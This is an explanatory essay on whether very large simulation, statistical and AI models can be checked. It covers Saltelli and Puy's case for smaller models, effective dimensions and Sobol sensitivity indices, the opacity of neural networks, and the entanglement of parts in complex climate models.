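# Can very large models be checked? The dispute over complexity and inspection in simulation, statistics and AI

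## What a very large model is, and what it means to inspect one

A mathematical model is a set of rules and numbers that represents some part of the world, and most models now run as computer programs. Governments use them to plan for epidemics, water shortages and the disposal of nuclear waste. Many of these programs began decades ago as a handful of equations and now have hundreds of parameters. Statisticians, philosophers and modellers disagree about whether anyone can still check them. The dispute now includes artificial intelligence (AI), where the largest models contain billions of numbers that no person chose.

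The applied statistician Andrea Saltelli hopes modellers will be humbler and rein in their appetite for "monster models that are impossible to inspect and explore", a phrase that describes what worries the critics. He said this in *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models* (Tarran, 2023), an interview for Real World Data Science, a Royal Statistical Society publication. Tarran had asked what effect he hoped *The Politics of Modelling* would have. Saltelli edited the book with Monica Di Fiore, and it grew out of a manifesto he and others published in *Nature* in 2020. He also wanted the public to be more wary, and to want to know the uncertainty range around a number and whether the number leaves anything out.

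Saltelli's reasons had more to do with politics than with computing. He said that a model seems to gain authority as it grows, while any of its assumptions may change the result substantially. The people who choose those assumptions tend to be professionals who could work from home during a lockdown, and they may see the problem differently from a factory worker who loses pay when the plant closes. Saltelli wanted the people affected by a policy to join the discussion, with the model as one tool among others, and for that purpose it "must not be too complex". A model that satisfied every specialist who examined it might still be too complex if the other people in the discussion could not follow it.

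Saltelli was speaking about mathematical models used in policy, above all the Covid-19 models. He mentioned AI only in passing, as one of several things whose regulation always seems urgent. He also distinguished models from algorithms, which he thought social scientists had studied far more closely. Anyone who applies his complaint to large AI models therefore has to show that it also holds for them.

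### From two parameters to nine hundred

The standard teaching example in epidemiology has three compartments. Everyone in a population of N people is susceptible (S), infected (I) or recovered (R), and two rules move people along each day:

new infections = β × S × I / N

recoveries = γ × I

Under the first rule, new infections rise with the number of infected people and with the share of the population they can still infect. Under the second, a fixed fraction of the infected recovers each day. The model's parameters, β and γ, are numbers that somebody has to measure, guess or fit before the program can run. Suppose β is 0.5 a day and γ is 0.25 a day, so that an infection lasts four days on average. In a town of a million where 1,000 people are infected and nearly everyone else is susceptible, the program adds about 500 infections on the first day, subtracts 250 recoveries, and repeats the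 calculation with the new totals. By the end of the epidemic, about 80 per cent of the town has had the disease.

This is a simulation model, in which modellers write down the rules and the program computes what follows from them. A statistical model of the same outbreak could ignore the rules. An analyst would plot the daily case counts, fit a curve with a starting level and a growth rate, and extend it. The curve would show infections growing by about a quarter each day, but nothing in it would represent the town running out of people to infect, so the forecast would keep rising until the curve was refitted to new data. *COVID-19 Modeling* (2020), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, likewise separates models that use scientific understanding of disease and behaviour from models that rely only on patterns in data. The two kinds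 overlap, since modellers often fit a simulation's parameters to data, and *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* lists hybrids as a separate type. Large neural networks are an extreme form of statistical model.

Modellers have to expand the small model to answer policy questions. To estimate the effect of closing schools, they have to separate children from adults, and with ten age groups the single β becomes a table of a hundred rates, one for each pairing of a group that infects with a group that catches the disease. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, including Saltelli, 2022) compares three Covid-19 models that add other kinds of detail. The simplest lets immunity fade, so it has to distinguish people who have never had the virus from people whose protection has gone. The next adds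 vaccination. The most detailed allows for different vaccination strategies, and it separately counts people with one dose, people with two, people in whom either protection has faded, and the infections that follow. The Imperial College model of Covid-19, which Puy and colleagues place in the same lineage, has more than 900 parameters.

No agreed number of parameters makes a model "very large". Checking a model depends on whether a person can still follow how its parts act together, and either tangled code or a large number of parameters can make that impossible.

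### Checking the small model

Verification means checking that a program computes what its authors intended. In the epidemic program, S, I and R must always add up to N. If a programmer subtracts new infections from S but forgets to add them to I, the total immediately falls below N, which reveals the mistake. Validation means checking that the output matches the part of the world the model is meant to describe, here a real outbreak. A program without bugs can still fail validation. For example, the three-compartment model treats recovery as permanent, which is wrong for any disease that people can catch twice.

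A good match with data is weaker evidence for a model than it looks. Early in an outbreak, case counts can be used to estimate little more than the difference between β and γ. Infections grow by a quarter each day whether the values are 0.5 and 0.25 or 0.4 and 0.15, yet the first pair ends with about 80 per cent of the town infected and the second with about 90. *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies* (Basu and Andrews, 2013), a guide for readers of health models, gives a theoretical example in which a similar ambiguity changes the predicted effect of treatment. In the example, all that is known about early HIV infection is that each person infects six others during it. Six infections a month for one month would fit that fact, and so would two a month for three months. Treatment that starts after the first month would prevent none of the six infections in the first case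 and four in the second. Basu and Andrews conclude that fitting data can screen out a bad model but cannot prove that a model is correct.

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's uncertain inputs to learn which of them drive its output. For example, if γ stays at 0.25 and β drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of the town that catches the disease falls from about 80 to about 65 per cent. Puy and colleagues do this more thoroughly by giving each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, which may reflect measurement error, natural variation or expert judgement, and running the model on many combinations of values. But varying β and γ cannot show what happens if immunity fades, because the program has no rule by which a recovered person can fall ill again. Uncertainty about a model's rules is called structural uncertainty. Basu and Andrews warn that it can change a projection more than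 the parameter values do, although typical sensitivity analyses leave it out.

British officials use the same vocabulary well beyond epidemics. *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the UK government's official guidance on assuring the quality of analysis. Its verification and validation checks cover anything that turns an input into an output, from machine-learning models to sums on the back of a napkin, according to *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for government analysts. The 2025 edition added material on "black box" models, as the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) records. Despite the shared vocabulary, universal criteria for telling good models from bad are still being developed, at least in public health, according to *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*.

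### Four meanings of "inspect"

Inspecting a model can mean any of four activities, and success in one does not guarantee success in the next.

The most literal way to inspect a model is to read its code. A careful reader of the epidemic program would spot the forgotten addition to I without running it. Reading requires skill and access to the code, and each added line makes it slower.

Another way to inspect a model is to rerun the program and see whether it gives the same result, which requires the original data and settings as well as the code. GAO's *Infectious Disease Modeling* (2020) examined models that US health agencies had used for Ebola, Zika and pandemic influenza. HSToday reported that the agencies had generally followed recognised steps, including verification and validation, but that for four of the ten models reviewed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not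 provided all the details needed to reproduce the results. Even an exact rerun won't expose a mistake in the program, because the program will repeat the mistake every time.

Anyone who can run a model can vary its inputs, even without seeing the code. The obstacle here is time. Puy and colleagues point out that if a model needs days for a single combination of inputs, nobody can run it the hundreds or thousands of times that a proper analysis requires. Even if its code is public and its results are reproducible, its users will not know how uncertain its forecasts are.

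The hardest activity is tracing a result to the assumption that caused it. If the three-compartment program forecasts that an epidemic will end for good, it is easy to see that the cause is the assumption that nobody leaves the recovered compartment. In a model with hundreds of parameters, the cause may be a combination of assumptions, none of which would have produced the result alone. In neural networks, tracing can be much harder than the other activities. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, observes that people can examine every weight in a network, even if there are billions, and that a computer handles them without trouble. But people generally cannot translate the weights into statements about the thing the network models in order to understand how the network's parts contribute to an output.

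Saltelli's proposals in the interview with Tarran cover most of this. He wanted modellers to take the reproducibility of models seriously and users to ask for uncertainty ranges. He also recommended "assumption hunting", his name for searching a model's construction for the choices that shaped it. He did not ask anyone to read code. His complaint is mainly about varying and tracing, and publishing a very large model's source code would address only a small part of it.

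### What stands in the way

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three obstacles to inspecting a model. A company or state may keep the model's workings secret. The person inspecting it may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the model's scale and the form of its calculations may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it, a condition close to what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity.

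The distinction matters because each obstacle needs a different remedy. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and training helps a reader who lacks expertise, but neither helps much when a model is very large. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. A law that forced its owner to publish it would probably be enough to let outsiders understand it. If the same law applied to a large neural network, they would get a very long list of numbers, which would be little help in understanding it.

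Even an expert with full access has to decide what to look at. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that scientists depend on systems they often cannot make fully transparent. She therefore asks for partial transparency, at whichever level of the system a given task requires. She describes three levels: the algorithm, its implementation in code, and a run of that code on particular hardware and data.

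In the epidemic example, the algorithm is the pair of rules. Its realisation in code includes many details that the rules leave open, such as how the program divides up time and which ready-made functions it calls. Errors in the code can go unnoticed because the program still runs and returns a plausible number. In Creel's example from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that their field had been unaware of, even though they knew the algorithm well.

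Other faults appear only when the program runs. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the corruption. Faults can also come from the input data. If police arrest one racial group more often than another for the same conduct, a risk score that counts prior arrests will reproduce that disparity even if its code has no errors.

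Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Someone who has a small neural network's weights and input can trace the response of every neuron, but may still not know why the network classified a picture correctly. Duede is more pessimistic about deep networks, and holds that people know neither which algorithm such a network has learned nor how its weights implement that algorithm.

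Saltelli's complaint has four competing answers. He and his co-authors would build smaller models, or at least stop adding detail that the available knowledge cannot support. Some philosophers of science hold that the parts of a complex model become so entangled that nobody can check them separately. Others reply that whether a model can be checked depends on how people build and test it, and that a large model can be inspected if its developers wrote and tested it with inspection in mind. Defenders of computational reliabilism would judge a model by its record of trustworthy results, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. Doboszewski and Elder compare this approach with the way scientists come to trust an instrument.

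## The case for building smaller models

Besides worrying about who gets a say in a decision, Saltelli makes a technical argument, developed largely with Arnald Puy, a geographer who studies models of water use. Every detail in a model brings in numbers that nobody knows exactly. Past some point, they argue, the accumulated uncertainty outweighs whatever the detail was meant to capture. They have in mind mainly simulations whose results can't be checked against data, such as a forecast of how much radioactivity will leak from a waste store.

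### The 2020 manifesto

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in June 2020, while governments were using epidemic models to decide on lockdowns. They asked modellers to mind their assumptions, their hubris, their framing, the consequences of their numbers and what they do not know. Much of the manifesto is about candour. They complain, for example, that a forecast of 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 looks exact to two digits, even though varying a single parameter gave anything from 410,000 to 550,000.

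The manifesto's case against large models rests on its first two principles. Under "mind the assumptions", it calls for a global sensitivity analysis, which varies everything uncertain at once, including both inputs and equations. This often reveals far more uncertainty than the modellers first claimed. When Puy, Saltelli and Samuele Lo Piano ran one on forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. The manifesto also criticises models that need inputs for which there is no reliable information. For example, a model that guides British transport policy depends on a guess about how many passengers will share each car in 30 years.

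Under the heading "mind the hubris", Saltelli and colleagues argue that modellers who add more phenomena may fit past data better but will typically predict less accurately. Each new parameter adds uncertainty to the output, a build-up they call the uncertainty cascade. Their extreme example is the US Department of Energy's model of the risk of burying radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict safety over a million years. Yet one key variable, the time water takes to percolate down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, which they conclude made the model's size irrelevant.

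Yucca Mountain is good evidence that detail can be wasted effort, but weak evidence that it makes a forecast worse, as the uncertainty cascade implies. A thousandfold uncertainty in one input would have swamped a three-parameter model just as thoroughly. The extra sub-models could not reduce that uncertainty, but they did not cause it either. For the stronger claim, the manifesto cites HIV, where a simple model based on promiscuity proved more reliable than a more complex one based on how often people had sex. But the manifesto's best-known example of models that serve society well is weather forecasting, which relies on some of the largest simulations in existence. Forecasters have tested millions of their predictions against what happened.

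The warning about hubris rests on a trade-off known as O'Neill's conjecture, after a 1971 paper. A model that is too simple omits something important and errs consistently in one direction, which statisticians call bias. Adding complexity reduces this bias but requires more estimated parameters, whose errors build up in the output. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore (2024), in *Mathematical models*, plot the two kinds of error as curves against complexity. The best model lies where the total error is lowest.

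The level of complexity that minimises error is easier to find with data. Statisticians can use standard tests that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, and can check its predictions on data they held back. Even small models can fail that check. Janssen and Yang (2026) report in *Beware of complexity bias* that a river model with only 15 parameters did much worse on new events than on the data used to fit it. A modeller projecting far into the future has no such data and cannot find the minimum this way. Saltelli, in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, asks for "an optimum trade-off between complexity and error", since the conjecture does not favour the smallest possible model.

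### Four dangers of growth

*Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022), a chapter in a book Saltelli edited with Di Fiore, describes four dangers: an explosion of the "uncertainty space", black-boxing, computational exhaustion and attachment to the model.

The uncertainty space is the set of all combinations of values that a model's uncertain parameters could take. If each parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the space is a line for one parameter, a square for two, a cube for three and a k-dimensional box for k. Ten points cover the line at intervals of 0.1. The same spacing takes 100 points in the square, 1,000 in the cube and 10^k in the box. Each point requires one run of the model, so a model with ten uncertain parameters would need ten billion runs.

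Most of that box is corners. A circle drawn inside a square leaves out 21 per cent of the area, and a ball inside a cube leaves out nearly half the volume. In ten dimensions the corners hold 99.7 per cent of it. Puy and Saltelli say that interactions, in which several parameters together have an effect that they would not have separately, tend to occur in the corners and edges. The number of possible interactions among k parameters is

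2^k − k − 1

This formula counts every subset of the parameters except the empty one and the k subsets with a single member. It gives 4 interactions for three parameters, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. (The chapter prints 1,024 for ten, which is 2^10 without the subtraction.) These are upper limits. A parameter that hardly affects the output adds a dimension to the box and roughly doubles the number of possible interactions without making the forecast less certain.

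Black-boxing means people can no longer grasp intuitively how the model behaves. Old, long programs are prone to coding errors, but Puy and Saltelli also worry about assumptions, which the usual code checks will miss. Their main example is integrated assessment models, which governments use to compare climate policies. After the Paris agreement of 2015, modellers made the 1.5 °C goal reachable in their models by assuming that countries would remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale, with a technology still at an early stage of development. In another example, an assumption about whether farmers prefer slow-maturing or fast-maturing maize could leave several million people without insurance payouts. Puy and Saltelli think integrated assessment models now contain so many assumptions that peer reviewers effectively cannot check them.

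Puy and Saltelli's warning about computing demands starts with chip design. Until about 2006, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing the power it needed per unit of area. Since then they have had to leave part of each chip idle to stop it overheating. Storage is a problem too. The 100 climate models in the comparison project that Puy and Saltelli cite produced about 80 petabytes of data, and at a resolution of one kilometre the output might reach 45,000 petabytes. Greater detail also slows each run, so modellers can do fewer runs for a sensitivity analysis.

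To measure modellers' attachment to particular models, Puy and Saltelli repeated a study by Addor and Melsen. The earlier study covered about 1,500 papers that used seven hydrological models, and the first author's institution was enough to predict the choice of model in 74 per cent of them. Puy and Saltelli got 75 per cent with about 1,000 papers and 13 other models. Utrecht University, for instance, used one model in 91 per cent of its 33 papers. These counts suggest that modellers often choose by habit. They do not show that size causes the habit, since INRAE, a French research institute, used GR4J, a small river-flow model with four parameters, in all 15 of its papers.

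### Dividing up the uncertainty

To connect complexity with uncertainty, Puy and colleagues needed a better measure of complexity than the number of parameters. They began with the variance of a model's output, V(y), which measures how widely the results spread when all the uncertain parameters vary together.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' devised a way to divide that variance into shares. The share that comes from one parameter acting alone is its first-order index:

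S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] / V(y)

To calculate it, the analyst holds x_i at one value, averages the output over all the other parameters, and repeats this for many values of x_i. If the averages differ a lot, x_i matters by itself. Further indices measure what pairs and larger groups contribute through their interactions. If the parameters are independent, all the shares add up to 1. For three parameters:

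S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + S_12 + S_13 + S_23 + S_123 = 1

A large model has too many of these terms to calculate. Analysts therefore often use the total-order index, which adds up every share in which a given parameter takes part. For the first of three parameters this is T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123, and in general

T_i = E[V(y | all parameters except x_i)] / V(y)

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the value of every parameter except x_i.

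Puy and colleagues use these indices to define two effective dimensions:

- k_t is the number of parameters whose total-order index is above 0.05. It measures how many parameters matter.
- k_s is the smallest order of interaction at which the shares, added up from single parameters to pairs, triplets and so on, reach 0.99. It measures how many parameters an analyst has to consider together.

Analysts commonly use the 0.05 threshold to screen out parameters that do not matter, and Puy and colleagues call the choice of the 0.99 threshold arbitrary. They calculated shares only up to triplets and recorded k_s as 4 or more where these shares fell short of 0.99.

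Puy and colleagues see little reason to keep the surplus parameters when a model has far more than its k_t. They cite the irrigation modules of many global water models, which contain several equations and take a lot of computing, yet behave much like a linear regression on irrigated area. Removing these surplus parameters is the least controversial way to make a model smaller, because the output barely changes. The modeller still has to check that a parameter with no influence on one output does not matter for another.

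### A product and an average

Puy and colleagues illustrate the link between complexity and uncertainty with Sobol's G function, a standard test case that multiplies k factors together:

y = product of (|4x_i − 2| + a_i) / (1 + a_i)

Each x_i is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The coefficient a_i controls how much x_i matters, from a great deal when a_i is 0 to hardly at all when it is 99.

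The extreme case, with every a_i equal to 0, needs only arithmetic. Each factor is then |4x_i − 2|, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. It has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3, so the mean of its square is 4/3. Because the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, and the same holds for the squares. The mean of y therefore stays at 1 however many factors there are, while

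variance of y = (4/3)^k − 1

Puy and colleagues measure uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here it rises from 0.58 with one input to 4.09 with ten, mostly because of interactions. With two inputs, each input alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance and their interaction for 1/7. With ten, the inputs' separate effects together account for only a fifth of the variance. In that case, k_t is 10 and k_s is 6.

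Averaging the same k factors instead of multiplying them reverses the result. The mean is still 1, but the variance is 1/(3k), so it falls as k grows.

| Number of inputs (k) | Coefficient of variation, product | Coefficient of variation, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 0.18 |

The effect of a new parameter on a model's uncertainty depends on how it enters the model. If modellers multiply an uncertain estimate of a leak by the uncertain fraction that reaches a well, the relative uncertainty grows. If they replace one poorly known national figure with the average of 50 regional measurements, the errors partly cancel and the more detailed model gives a narrower range. This requires the regional errors to be independent, which they will not be if every region used the same faulty instrument.

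The average also shows a weakness in k_t. When k inputs matter equally, each has a total-order index of 1/k. With 20 or more such inputs, none exceeds the 0.05 threshold, so k_t is zero even though the inputs together account for all the variance.

Puy and colleagues note that models with different effective dimensions can have the same output variance, and they do not claim that every new parameter widens the range. But in the simulation behind their illustration, they deliberately favoured the product case, in which inputs interact. They drew the a_i at random from five values, weighted so that 70 per cent of the draws were 0 or 1.

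### What Puy and colleagues found

To test whether the link holds more generally, Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial functions by combining shapes picked at random from a set of 13, ranging from straight lines to curves with several peaks, and varying the number of parameters and interactions. Uncertainty tended to rise when the number of parameters and the order of the interactions rose together. Extra parameters did not necessarily increase uncertainty when interactions were limited, but adding interactions increased it even with the number of parameters fixed at 15.

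This test is impressively broad, but it only partly resembles model-building. Each interaction in these functions is an extra term, whereas a modeller who adds detail often replaces a crude term with a finer one. Puy and colleagues also write that low-order effects usually dominate in mathematical models, so the functions with the strongest interactions may be the least typical.

Puy and colleagues then turned to models from three fields. One simulates radioactive material leaking from a repository through a surrounding buffer and rock into the biosphere, where people and animals drink contaminated water. The Nuclear Energy Agency published this model, which has ten uncertain parameters, in a 1987 report that Saltelli co-wrote. Over the four stages of the leak, k_t rose from 1 to 2, then 5, then 6, and k_s rose from 1 to 2 and then to 4 or more. Uncertainty grew at each stage, and it grew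 most between the buffer and the rock.

US regulators usually limit the dose of radiation that people may receive, as at Yucca Mountain. Puy and colleagues propose limiting the radioactivity that leaves the buffer instead, because nobody can predict with much confidence where it goes next. Regulators could then use a shorter model that stops at the buffer, but only because they would be regulating a different quantity. That model would not help a regulator who has to know the dose.

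The irrigation model estimates how much water farmers withdraw for a wheat crop. It first calculates how much water a reference crop loses to the air, for which scientists have about 50 competing equations. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. Puy and colleagues added a switch that chose between these two at random in each run. The effective dimensions rose only slightly (k_t for the final estimate rose from 5 to 6 and k_s from 2 to 3), but the output became far more uncertain than with either equation alone.

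The three epidemic models, which differ in how they treat vaccination, allow the cleanest comparison because Puy and colleagues could follow the same five groups of people in each. k_s was 2 for all five groups in the simplest model, 3 in the model with a vaccine, and 4 or more for four of the groups in the most detailed one. The simplest model generally gave the narrowest range of outputs and the most detailed the widest, especially later in the simulated epidemic. But the simplest model and the one with a vaccine had almost identical output variance, so adding vaccination barely changed the uncertainty.

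Puy and colleagues prefer the simplest of these models for forecasting infections and the middle one for studying the effects of vaccination, because the third model's added detail makes it harder to choose between policies. A government deciding whether to delay second doses would still need a model that distinguishes one dose from two, even if its results ranged widely.

They limit these conclusions to process-based models (simulations built from scientific principles) that lack data for training or validation. They describe their stance as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful". They accept that a detailed model can help explore what a set of assumptions implies and may reveal unexpected behaviour. They object when modellers give precise results from a complex model without having tested how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output.

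### When the wider range is the truer one

A simple model may give a narrow range of forecasts only because it treats unknown quantities as known. The three-compartment epidemic model, for example, assumes that immunity never fades. A modeller who adds a rate of fading, with a distribution that reflects the uncertainty about it, will often get a wider range. The range widens without any loss of knowledge about the disease, because the earlier one left out this uncertainty and was too narrow.

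In the irrigation model, for example, the version with a single equation looked more certain because it ignored the disagreement about which equation to use. Puy and colleagues themselves say that relying on one equation overlooks an important source of uncertainty. More recent work on Spain's Tormes River supports the point. According to IMDEA Water's *A single model is not enough* (2026), researchers who combined several hydrological and economic models found that relying on a single one can create a false sense of certainty, and their remedy was to use more models.

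A narrow range can also be wrong. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a forecast into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In a hypothetical example, a simple model of hospital admissions is 30 a day too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A detailed model is 5 a day too low on average, with a standard deviation of 25. Despite its much higher variance, the detailed model has a smaller typical error, about 25 admissions a day compared with about 32 for the simple model.

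Effective dimensions help to explain the variance but not the bias. Puy and colleagues acknowledge that without validation data modellers can usually assess only one side of O'Neill's trade-off. Their results therefore support the claim that detail tends to make estimates more uncertain when modellers account for that uncertainty properly, but not the manifesto's stronger claim that predictions typically become less accurate. Testing the stronger claim would require data on real outcomes, which by definition are not available for these models.

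A detailed model cannot help anyone choose a policy if its full range of uncertainty is so wide that every policy looks equally good, even if that range is correct. A simpler model of a different quantity may be more useful, as Puy and colleagues propose for nuclear waste. If developers calculated the range at each stage of a model's growth, they would see when it had become too wide to guide a choice.

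### Neglect and motive

Few modellers seem to do this. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, collected 2,942 papers that used water models. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 30 per cent of those reported a technical sensitivity analysis in the main text. Researchers who examined the uncertainty of the output mostly changed one input at a time, which cannot detect interactions. The team concludes that about 90 per cent of the papers may have published numbers without a stringent analysis. It cannot be certain because it read in full only the papers that used the relevant words.

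The same team estimates that changing one input at a time in PCR-GLOBWB, a global water model with 44 parameters, explores about 4 parts in 10^24 of its uncertainty space. The figure matches the share of a 44-dimensional box filled by the largest ball that fits inside it. This calculation treats all 44 parameters equally, although Puy and colleagues had argued in 2022 that only the influential ones determine how complex a model really is. If six of the 44 matter, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent, which is still a poor search but far from zero.

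Saltelli and his co-authors often suggest that modellers neglect uncertainty because doing so serves their interests. Puy and Saltelli write that larger models carry more authority and are easier to defend against criticism, and that some modellers may resist a full account of uncertainty to protect that authority. *Digital twins of the earth science*, a post by critics of a project to simulate the whole planet, goes further and claims that climate modellers use their central position to increase their political standing and funding.

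Tamsin Edwards, who works on uncertainty in environmental models, had objected to this kind of claim years earlier. In *Whether environmental modellers are wrong* (2014), she replied to an article by Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz that criticised complex models used in policy. She agreed that modellers should be open and self-critical, but asked whether an incomplete analysis indicates bad intentions when modellers may lack computing power, staff time or statistical expertise. In her experience, modellers already need tactful persuasion to accept wider ranges, and accusations would not help.

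Edwards also thought the article had overlooked existing research. Climate scientists had already asked which uncertainties matter most, including for the projections that Britain uses to plan for climate change. Besides analysing sensitivity to parameters, some of this work also tried to estimate the error from processes that the models represent badly.

The survey of water papers cannot settle this disagreement, because a shortage of time and a wish for prestige would both produce papers without sensitivity analyses. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore describe a temptation that requires neither conspiracy nor ambition. Analysts who find their output too uncertain may go back and narrow the assumed uncertainty of the inputs. They tell modellers who fear what an analysis might reveal that "it is better to deconstruct oneself systematically than to be deconstructed in the field". If interactions widen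 a model's range, they do so regardless of why its developers added the detail.

### Detail as a guide to research

Some ecologists defend detailed models by arguing that simple ones hide complexity instead of removing it. A simple population model may have a single growth rate, which is easy to estimate from data but does little to explain why the population grows. To learn that, researchers have to split the rate into births, deaths and whatever affects them. These ecologists also suspect that simple models seem to apply widely only because people hold them to a lower standard of fit.

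Climate science is their best example. Its models have become more complex, and at one stage their ranges widened. But the effort to represent the climate more fully also stimulated research on the land carbon cycle, clouds and aerosols, the small particles that affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. A model that left these out would have given nobody a reason to measure them, so in this view a new and poorly known parameter is useful as a question for research.

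Global water modellers have taken a similar position. A 2025 review by Robert Reinecke and others, summarised in STARS4Water's *Uncertainties as a guide for global water model advancement*, examines the main sources of uncertainty in these models and proposes ways to reduce them. The reviewers expect larger and more accurate datasets and better knowledge of the processes to make the models more accurate. They use uncertainty to identify what to improve, whereas Puy and Saltelli would often treat it as a reason to stop adding detail.

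The right response depends partly on whether scientists can obtain the missing knowledge and partly on when somebody needs the answer. Scientists can measure aerosols, but they cannot observe how water will move through a mountain over the next million years, and adding that process to a model will not create the data. A parameter that will take twenty years to measure may be a good reason to build a detailed research model, but it is little help to a minister who has to decide this month.

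The two positions conflict directly over the plan to build "digital twins" of the Earth, highly detailed simulations of the planet for use in climate policy. The European Commission launched one such project, Destination Earth, in 2022. Eleven critics, including Saltelli and Puy, consider such twins a poor use of resources. According to the University of Birmingham's *Experts Criticize Global Digital Twin Project*, one of their arguments is that a finer grid will not remove the need for "effective parameters", summary numbers that represent complicated things such as soil and vegetation. In *Bring digital twins back to Earth*, Saltelli (2024) calls for stringent controls on such projects and for data from a wider range of sources, including traditional knowledge.

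Other researchers have tried to make large models easier to analyse without shrinking them. Flood-loss models cover wide areas and take a lot of computing time to run, but JBA Trust's *Uncertainty in complex flood risk models* describes a practical way to vary many of their inputs together, including structural choices such as how finely to map the exposed buildings. If such methods work widely, computing time becomes a weaker argument for small models.

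Puy has also written *softwareRisk*, a package for the statistical language R, to examine existing models. It treats a scientific program as a network of functions that call one another. It scores each function by how many separate paths run through its code, how many other functions call it, and how often it lies on the route between others. It then picks out the chains of calls most likely to create errors and pass them on, so that a person with limited time knows where to start reading.

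## The claim that complex models cannot be checked part by part

A tool such as Puy's *softwareRisk* is useful only if a person can find faults by examining one part of a program at a time. Several philosophers of science doubt that this is possible for the most complex models. Saltelli and his co-authors often blame modellers for neglecting checks, but these philosophers think even a careful team with plenty of time and money would have the same problem. They point to the limits of human knowledge, the way climate models grow, and the number of routes a computer can take through a program.

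### More steps than anyone can know

Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Some of this opacity comes from circumstance. In *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), Symons and Alvarado give the example of legacy code, which earlier programmers wrote, perhaps in a language that has since fallen out of favour. The code may still work even though its current users don't know how it does. A patient reader could sometimes work it out.

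Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. In his definition, which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. A computer that performs a billion operations a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person who checked one operation a second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

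Nobody can therefore confirm the output by following every operation. How much this matters depends on which elements are relevant. Suppose the three-compartment epidemic program recalculates its totals for every second of a simulated year, which takes more than 31 million updates. If every update is relevant, even this two-parameter model is opaque in practice, and making models smaller would hardly help. But if only the two rules and the length of the time step are relevant, a person can easily know them all.

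Essential opacity also doesn't prevent people from finding errors. Someone who adds up S, I and R at the end of the simulated year will catch the programmer's forgotten addition to I without checking any of the updates. Defenders of computational reliabilism can likewise accept that a simulation is opaque and still trust it.

Humphreys concluded more broadly that computational methods "push humans away from the centre" of the search for knowledge and that computers were becoming a new kind of scientific authority. Ratti disputes this for machine learning and treats scientists' control over their tools as a matter of degree, which increases as they become better able to tell whether a tool meets the standards of their field and to explain how it reached a result. Humphreys was right that complete knowledge of a long computation is impossible, but scientists had managed without complete knowledge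 before. He acknowledged that no individual controls the whole inquiry in very large collaborations, although he thought computers had created a different kind of opacity.

### How the parts become entangled

Partial knowledge of a model is most useful when a person can test one part and trust the result after the parts are joined. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this isn't possible for complex simulations, particularly global climate models. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains their reasoning in detail before criticising it.

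A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and uses equations from physics to calculate how air, water and heat move between the cells. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers add sub-models, called parameterisations, that estimate their combined effect in each cell. Larger modules represent the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and land.

Lenhard and Winsberg call this modularity "fuzzy", partly because the modules affect one another continually while the model runs. Clouds shade the ground, for example, which slows evaporation and so changes how much moisture is available to form clouds. A cloud module may therefore behave differently inside the full model than it does alone. Modellers also develop each new module to work with the ones already in place, so it may depend on their quirks.

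Kludging makes complex models even harder to check part by part. A kludge is a clumsy, poorly understood repair that makes a program work but has unknown limits. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) describes chemical engineers who simulated an absorption column, a large steel structure used for chemical processing. They built the simulation partly from proprietary software that had a reputation for errors, and they couldn't see its code. To get sensible results, they changed their own code to compensate. Someone who didn't know about the faulty package would see no good reason for those changes.

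Other code comes to depend on such repairs, so removing one may break newer components. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. It can leave a model with features that nobody would choose today.

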